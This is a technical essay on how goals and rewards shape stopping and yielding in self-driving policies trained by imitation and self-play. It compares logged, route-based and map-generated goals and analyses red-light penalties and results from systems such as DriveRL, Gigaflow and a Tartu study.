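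A useful experiment would keep the logged starting positions and speeds and change only the goals. *TerraZero* combines logged starts with generated goals in one of its evaluations, where the policy trained on Waymo maps had a realism score of 0.745 on Waymo scenes. Training one policy with this combination and another with logged starts and logged goals would isolate the effect of the goals. The test would need to include goals placed past red lights and count violations.

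### Fixing the path and leaving the speed open

A goal can also avoid the leak by specifying where the car should drive but not how fast. Let ρ be a path on the map, a(t) the distance the car has covered along it at time t, and c(t) its distance to the side. The car's position is then

x(t) = ρ(a(t)) + c(t) · n

where n is a unit vector at right angles to the path. The goal supplies ρ, and the policy has to work out a(t) from the lights and the traffic.

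In the junction example, all three drives have the same path straight across the junction, and c(t) is close to zero throughout. Only a(t) differs, reaching 96, 45 or 69.6 m after eight seconds. If the light is simply red or green throughout, the path leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the driver will brake, and the light resolves it:

I(A; L | O, ρ) = 1 bit

The endpoint had reduced this value to zero. If a red light may change, the time of the change is unknown until it happens, as it was for the recorded driver.

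*Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2020) uses this split in a forecasting model called GoalNet. The model finds all lanes near a vehicle, follows them forward to a fixed distance and treats each possible sequence of lanes as a candidate path with no timing. For each path, it predicts the vehicle's movement along the path and to the side, using an 80 m strip of map that shows bends, the locations of traffic controls and the positions and speeds of nearby road users. The paper doesn't list the colour of traffic lights among these inputs, which a driving policy would also need.

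During training, GoalNet treats a path as correct if the vehicle stays close enough to it laterally, no matter how far the vehicle gets. A slow or stationary car may fit several paths, and the model then gives each of the G matching paths a weight of 1/G. For the car that stopped at the line, the left, right and straight paths would each have a weight of one third. Equal weights accurately represent the missing information in a forecast, but if a developer passed them to a policy as its goal, they would reveal that the car never got past the line. Drawing one path at random avoids this direct signal but brings back the small leak from guessing the branch.

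The path has to come from the map, because a path drawn through the recorded positions would end where the driver stopped, and its swerves would reveal obstacles in advance. Even a path along lane centres can leak information if it includes the driver's choice of lane. If the driver moves to the left lane to pass a bus that is about to stop, a path in that lane reveals that the right lane will be blocked. TrafficBots' destinations have the same problem, because they continue from the driver's last lane. A route that names only the roads would avoid this, and the policy would have to choose the lane itself, except where the next turn requires a particular lane.

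A path can also be too restrictive. Drivers sometimes have to leave their lane to get round a parked van or make room for an ambulance. GoalNet handles this with an extra prediction that follows no path. In one example, this prediction got a probability of 2% for a car following its lane and 27% for a car passing another. A policy needs similar freedom, so the path should guide its steering without fixing it exactly.

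### Choosing between the options

For behavioural cloning, the best of these options is probably a road-level route taken from the log and extended to a fixed distance from the start, using the driver's real route instead of a guessed one wherever the dataset provides it. For self-play, generated goals are simpler and leak less. The table assumes that the developer supplies goals in the same form when the policy is used.

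| Option | Information needed | Remaining leak | Match with a real navigation system | Realism of the trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint of the recording | Recorded positions | Stops, yielding and often the timing of a light change | Poor | High, but trips end wherever the recording did |
| Destination a fixed number of steps past the endpoint | Recorded positions and connected lanes | Still shifts with the endpoint; waiting pedestrians and cyclists keep a goal where they stand | Fair | High up to the end of the recording |
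| Point a fixed distance from the start | Recorded path and connected lanes | Branch guesses and choice of lane | Good | High, apart from wrong guesses |
| Points issued in sequence | A route that continues past the recording | None from the sequence; any leak in the route remains | Very good | As good as the route |
| Route mask in use only | A forecasting model based on a lane graph, and a correct route when driving | None through the goal in training | Very good | High in training, which uses recorded drives |
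| Goals generated from the map | Connected lanes; no recorded drives | None from lights or traffic | Good if the spacing and arrival rules match | Low to moderate, with too many turns unless weighted |
| Path with the speed left open | Connected lanes and the intended branch | Choice of lane, and branch guesses if the path comes from a log | Very good | High if the policy may leave the path when necessary |

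## What teaches stopping and yielding when the goal does not

A clean goal neither reveals that the driver stopped nor teaches a policy to stop. The policy has to see the traffic light, and training has to teach it to obey. In behavioural cloning, it learns this from the recorded drivers, most of whom stopped at red. In reinforcement learning, the reward has to teach it, because otherwise waiting at an empty junction only delays the car's arrival. Yielding is harder to teach, because no signal shows which of two drivers should go first.

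### Logged goals in training, route goals in use

*DriveZero* reports the most detailed figures on red lights. Its driving policy, DriveRL, is trained by reinforcement learning in nuPlan scenes, and a camera-based policy then learns to copy it. DriveRL's inputs include the exact positions of nearby road users and a map with the state of each signal (unknown, red, yellow or green).

In training, DriveRL's goals are one or two positions that the recorded car reached later in the scene. The simulator draws them at random, favouring later moments, and keeps them for the whole scene. Half the time it moves a goal to the centre of a nearby lane, chosen from the four nearest within 20 m. A lane d metres away has weight (1 − d/20)², so a neighbouring lane 3.5 m away is about two thirds as likely as the car's own. This mostly moves the goal sideways, so a goal at the stop line stays close to the line.

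In use, the goals are two points on the route, at distances L/2 and L ahead of the car, where

L = min(L_remain, 12 · max(v, 5))

Here L_remain is the length of route left in metres and v is the car's speed in metres per second. A car waiting at a red light has v = 0, so L is 60 m if enough route remains. Its goals are 30 m and 60 m ahead, both beyond the stop line. At 12 m/s, the goals would be 72 m and 144 m ahead. The formula's minimum speed of 5 m/s prevents the deadlock described earlier for stopped cars.

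The training goal for the same waiting car depends on the light. Each training scene lasts 22 seconds. Suppose the driver accelerates at 1.5 m/s² when the light changes and settles at 12 m/s, and the simulator can draw goals from the whole scene:

| Recorded light | Farthest possible training goal | Chance that a single training goal is at the stop line | Goals in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red throughout | 0 m | 100% | 30 m and 60 m |
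| Green after 11 s | 84 m | 25% | 30 m and 60 m |
| Green after 4 s | 168 m | 3% | 30 m and 60 m |

The distances ignore lane snapping. The random timing makes this leak weaker than the one from a fixed endpoint, because the policy doesn't know which moment its goal came from, so the distance no longer corresponds to one average speed. But the goals still depend on how long the driver waited, so they fail the test for clean goals.

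DriveRL doesn't copy the recorded driver, so its goals can affect stopping only through the reward. It receives a reward of 0.5 the first time it comes within 1.5 m of a goal, and up to 1/110 per step for keeping to its lane, driving smoothly, leaving safe gaps and respecting the speed limit. It loses 1 for a collision. Reaching the goal doesn't end the scene, and the main version has no penalty for running a red light.

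If the goal is at the stop line, a waiting car gets the 0.5 reward at once and can probably keep collecting the small rewards without moving. So in training, a car at a red light often has nothing to gain by crossing. The network could learn from these scenes to stay put at red, and it might keep some of that habit when a navigator places the goals further on. But if the goal is beyond the line, discounting favours crossing on red when the road is empty, as it does in plain self-play.

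### What the light input and the red-light reward changed

Xiaomi's researchers tested the traffic-light input and a red-light reward separately, on three sets of nuPlan scenes. In each set, the other vehicles either replayed their recorded movements or followed a simple rule for keeping their distance, which makes six settings. The last column below compares two policies, one from each test, that both saw the lights and had no red-light reward. The researchers describe their set-up as the same.

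| Test scenes and traffic | Effect of showing the light | Effect of adding the red-light reward | Difference between the two comparable policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, replayed | +1.41 | −1.21 | 0.47 |
| Val14, reactive | +0.43 | −1.84 | 0.43 |
| Test14-hard, replayed | +1.86 | −3.14 | 3.50 |
| Test14-hard, reactive | +0.29 | −2.69 | 0.05 |
| Test14-random, replayed | +1.73 | −1.43 | 1.42 |
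| Test14-random, reactive | +1.65 | −1.30 | 0.80 |

Showing the light raised all six scores, by 1.2 points on average. The two comparable policies differ by almost as much, 1.1 points on average, which weakens this evidence. The six scores also come from only one trained policy per condition, so they aren't independent.

A gain would still make sense even though nuPlan doesn't penalise running a red light, because the light helps predict when cross traffic will arrive. The gain was larger with replayed traffic in all three sets, perhaps because replayed cars can't brake for a policy that crosses in front of them.

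The red-light reward cut violations from 3.88% to 2.03% but lowered all six scores, probably because waiting and braking can lose points for progress and comfort. A developer who chose between the two versions by benchmark score would therefore pick the one with nearly twice as many violations. Xiaomi's main version doesn't use the red-light reward.

The researchers don't report how many of the counted scenes contained a red light, so 3.88% doesn't mean that the policy stopped at 96% of red lights. NAVSIM's harder benchmark scores traffic-light compliance, and DriveRL got 99.6 and 98.1 out of 100 in its two stages. But no method in the comparison scored below 97.6, so this test hardly distinguishes between them. Xiaomi has also driven a version of the policy on public roads but hasn't published red-light figures for those drives.

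When the researchers gave the trained policy only the nearer route point, its average score barely changed, from 93.0 to 93.1. Giving it only the farther point lowered the score to 91.5. In a separate test, policies trained on only the later of two logged positions averaged 89.2, compared with 91.9 for the usual mixture. The nearer point probably helps the policy choose its lane and turn. These tests don't measure the leak, because the score doesn't account for red lights and the researchers didn't compare goals before the stop line with goals beyond it.

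### An experiment to find out what taught the stopping

If the car stops at red in the version without the red-light reward, something other than a red-light penalty must explain it. Cross traffic is an obvious candidate, as in plain self-play, and a queue ahead would also force the car to stop. The logged goals may also contribute, but Xiaomi's researchers do not test this.

To find out, a developer could train one policy on logged goals and another on clean route goals, both without the red-light reward. Everything else would stay the same, including the light input and the cross traffic.

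Both policies would then approach red lights with goals beyond the line, as in the tests described earlier. The tester would count violations per red light instead of per scene and repeat the training several times, because the differences may be small. If the policy trained on logged goals stopped more often, it learned some of its compliance from those goals. It could also stop less often, because it may have learned that a goal beyond the line means it can go. If both stopped equally often, the goals made little difference, and the policies more likely learned to stop from cross traffic.

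Training a second pair of policies with the red-light reward would show whether the source of the goals still matters once running the light is penalized.

### What a red-light penalty has to outweigh

Gigaflow, the self-play system mentioned earlier, combines clean goals with an explicit penalty. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, drew final goals at random from the whole map, with up to three waypoints on the way. The policy observes nearby stop lines and traffic lights. Its reward has nine terms:

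- rewards for reaching goals, for keeping to the lane and for moving forward
- penalties for collisions, for leaving the road, for harsh driving and for reversing
- a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light
- a small penalty for every time step, which stops while the car is stationary

The last term encourages the car to hurry while it is moving without punishing it for waiting. Discounting still does. Suppose that everything beyond the light is worth V to a car that crosses now, that crossing on red costs P, and that the light will turn green in n steps. Crossing now yields V − P and waiting yields γⁿV, so waiting is better only if

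P > (1 − γⁿ) · V

With V = 1 and γ = 0.99 per tenth of a second, the penalty P has to exceed 0.33 for a wait of 4 seconds, 0.63 for 10 seconds and 0.998 for a minute. With a penalty of 0.7, a car that knew how long each red light would last would therefore wait for a 10-second light but run a one-minute light.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran into this problem and limited red lights in training to 10 seconds. They report that the policy still waits at much longer lights in benchmarks, which they attribute to its reactive nature. It has no memory, so its actions can't depend on how long it has been waiting. They also randomised the signals heavily, with all lights off in a fifth of training episodes and some missing or always green in others.

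Another solution is to take away what the car would gain by crossing on red. In the Gigapixel simulator, Rowe and colleagues halt any vehicle that runs a red light and leave it in the scene as an obstacle. *TerraZero* can stop or remove offenders as well as penalise them. A halted car loses V, so waiting is better as long as the light changes before the episode ends. This works only if the car has reward to lose beyond the light, which it doesn't when its goal is an endpoint at the stop line.

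Gigaflow also provides direct evidence that the penalty affects stopping. The simulator varies the reward weights from car to car and gives the policy each car's weights as input. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that lowering the red-light weight made the same trained policy more willing to run red lights. Because the network is the same at every weight, differences in goal source or traffic during training can't explain the effect. The paper doesn't report violation rates for different weights, so the size of the effect is unknown.

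Gigaflow did use logged endpoints in its tests on Waymo scenes, as intermediate goals followed by two more points further along. This is less of a problem than training on them, because the policy had no chance to learn that such goals coincide with stopping.

### Which rules the Tartu policies learned

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for Tartu, the Estonian city where they want to test it on a real car. They trained on a map with 436 km of lanes and gave each car up to eight waypoints along a route, with a reward of 0.25 for reaching each one. The penalty for crossing a red stop line was a random value between 0 and 1, which the policy received as an input. In tests, they set it to 1. Traffic lights were off in half of the episodes. In the rest, they changed at random intervals of 0.5 to 10 seconds.

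Their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. Give-way signs are much more common in Tartu, so the researchers treated the line at every such sign as a give-way line and set no penalty for crossing it without stopping. They then tested the better of their two policies, a Transformer network, on CARLA routes and in situations they built on the Tartu map.

| Rule | Specific reward or penalty | Result |
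|---|---|---|
| Turn from the correct lane | None | One failure in 128 scenarios |
| Stop at a red light | Penalty for crossing the line | Violations remain, some through a loophole |
| Stop at a stop sign | None | Stops only when another vehicle is approaching |
| Give way when joining from a side road | None | Side-road car yields in 41% of 63 scenarios |
| Stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing | None | Stops in 39% of 64 scenarios |
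| Give way to a pedestrian already crossing | None | Yields in 85% of 64 scenarios |

The policy learned to turn from the correct lane without a specific reward for it, probably because turning from the wrong lane risks a collision and makes it harder to follow the lanes. It didn't always change lanes as a human would. It moved over only one to three seconds before left turns, but usually did so almost immediately for right turns.

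On CARLA, the Transformer broke far more rules than Gigaflow:

| CARLA routes | Red-light infractions, Gigaflow | Red-light infractions, Tartu | Stop-sign infractions, Gigaflow | Stop-sign infractions, Tartu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 0.01 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| LAV | 0.00 | 3.66 | 0.00 | 2.13 |
| Longest6 | 0.04 | 2.82 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and estimate that 84% occurred when the light changed after the car had already crossed the stop line. Their simulator doesn't penalise this, but CARLA apparently does if the car isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty by driving round the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the line covers only the lane that enters the junction. The policy could evidently see the red light and had a reason to respond to it, but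 driving round the line gave it a better reward than stopping. They suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction itself on red.

Differences in how the simulators define a violation don't explain the whole gap between the Transformer and Gigaflow. Even if only 16% of the Transformer's infractions counted, its rates would be about 0.35 to 0.6, well above Gigaflow's. Gigaflow's stop lines and penalty seem to have worked in much the same way, and the researchers couldn't explain why it had so few violations. However, Gigaflow's network was about ten times as large, and it trained on variants of CARLA's own maps.

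The Gigaflow paper's main text mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but its appendix describes one only for red lights. Gigaflow's stop-sign infractions were close to zero, while the Tartu policy, which had no stop-sign penalty, committed many. This suggests that Gigaflow did penalise running stop signs, but the comparison is inconclusive because the systems also differ in other ways.

### Who goes first when there is no signal

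Collision penalties teach cars to avoid each other, but they don't determine which car should wait. Suppose a car on a main road and one on a side road will collide if both continue. Arriving without delay is worth 1, a three-second wait reduces this to 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74, and a collision costs 1. Each cell gives the main-road car's reward first:

| | Side-road car goes | Side-road car waits |
|---|---|---|
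| **Main-road car goes** | −1, −1 | 1, 0.74 |
| **Main-road car waits** | 0.74, 1 | At most 0.74 each |

There are two stable solutions. In each, one car goes and the other waits, and neither can do better by changing only its own choice. The total reward is 1.74 in both. Traffic law allows only the solution in which the side-road car waits, but nothing in the reward favours it.

Sisask and colleagues tested this in 63 scenarios at junctions and roundabouts, where they timed two cars to collide if both held a constant speed. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided. The main-road car yielded in 59% of cases and the side-road car in 41%. Hiding the give-way line from the policy changed the outcome in one scenario. The policy had learned to coordinate the cars, but apparently from cues such as position and speed rather than from the line that gives one of them priority.

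The results at pedestrian crossings follow a similar pattern. When a pedestrian was already crossing, the policy passed behind them in 71% of cases, stopped in 14% and drove in front of them in 15%. The reported 85% yielding rate counts both passing behind and stopping. Passing behind someone avoids a collision, but many drivers and pedestrians would expect the car to stop. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb isn't yet in the way, so avoiding collisions gives the policy less incentive to stop.

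Longer training doesn't seem to fix the weakness of self-play policies among unfamiliar drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies for up to 100 billion steps, but this did not close the gap between their at-fault collisions in self-play traffic and in traffic controlled by simple rules. The gap was larger when the reward also covered comfort and lane alignment, which make driving smoother but don't address who has priority.

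Gigaflow makes the other drivers less predictable. A car can't observe the others' goals or reward weights, and some of them have only small penalties for collisions or running red lights. Up to 5% of the cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. This should teach a policy not to assume that others will give way. In tests on 44,097 Waymo scenes, the policy had 187 collisions, five of which the researchers judged avoidable and its fault. But a policy can drive defensively without knowing who has priority, and the researchers don't report how often the car that should have yielded did.

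The rule is also hard to write as a reward. A simulator can detect a red-light violation from the car's position and the colour of the light, but a failure to yield depends on what the other car would otherwise have done, and Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm for detecting it. The simulator could rerun the scene without the side-road car and check whether the main-road car would still have had to slow down. In the example above, a penalty of more than 0.26 for forcing the other car to wait would make waiting the better choice for the side-road car. But the extra simulation would take a lot of compute, and the penalty would need a rule for which car has priority at every kind of junction. Human driving data could supply the convention without such a rule, for example through Cornelisse and colleagues' penalty for departing from a cloned policy.

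### Yielding for too long

Avoiding collisions can also make a policy wait when it should go. In the CARLA tests, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car and met oncoming traffic. It and the oncoming vehicle braked in time, but then neither moved out of the way.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, found many such failures in a policy that had already trained for 100 billion steps of self-play. In 1,000 highly interactive Waymo scenes, each tested with eight kinds of traffic, the policy completed 68.4% of drives, ran out of time in 23.1% and caused a collision in only 3.8%. The researchers attribute most of the timeouts to cars that kept yielding or became deadlocked.

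Their remedy returns to a moment before the failure and lets the same policy try again in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a successful attempt only if no other vehicle has a new or earlier collision or leaves the road sooner as a result. The attempt must also succeed when repeated with new random choices. The policy then learns to drive as in the kept attempts when set to its normal style. This fixed 45.9% of the timeouts, while the same amount of extra self-play fixed 4.9%. At-fault collisions fell to 2.6%, slightly above the 2.2% after extra self-play. Switching the original policy to its aggressive style also raised its benchmark score, but increased at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 4.4%.

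The results are complicated by the fact that each car had to reach one goal, taken from the logs, within a scene of about nine seconds. If the recorded driver went first and never slowed down, a policy that lets another car pass may arrive too late, and the benchmark counts a timeout even if yielding was reasonable. *CounterPlay* also selects attempts that reach the logged goal in time, so it favours going first in scenes where the recorded driver did. The policy could learn to infer from a distant goal that it should go, and the choice of training examples would then bring back the leak.

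The safeguard for other vehicles covers collisions and leaving the road, but not forced braking. Wei and colleagues propose measuring what happens to the vehicles around the improved policy. Testing the policy in junction scenarios like those in the Tartu study, with goals that don't come from a log, would show whether it had learned when it has priority or had only become more likely to go.
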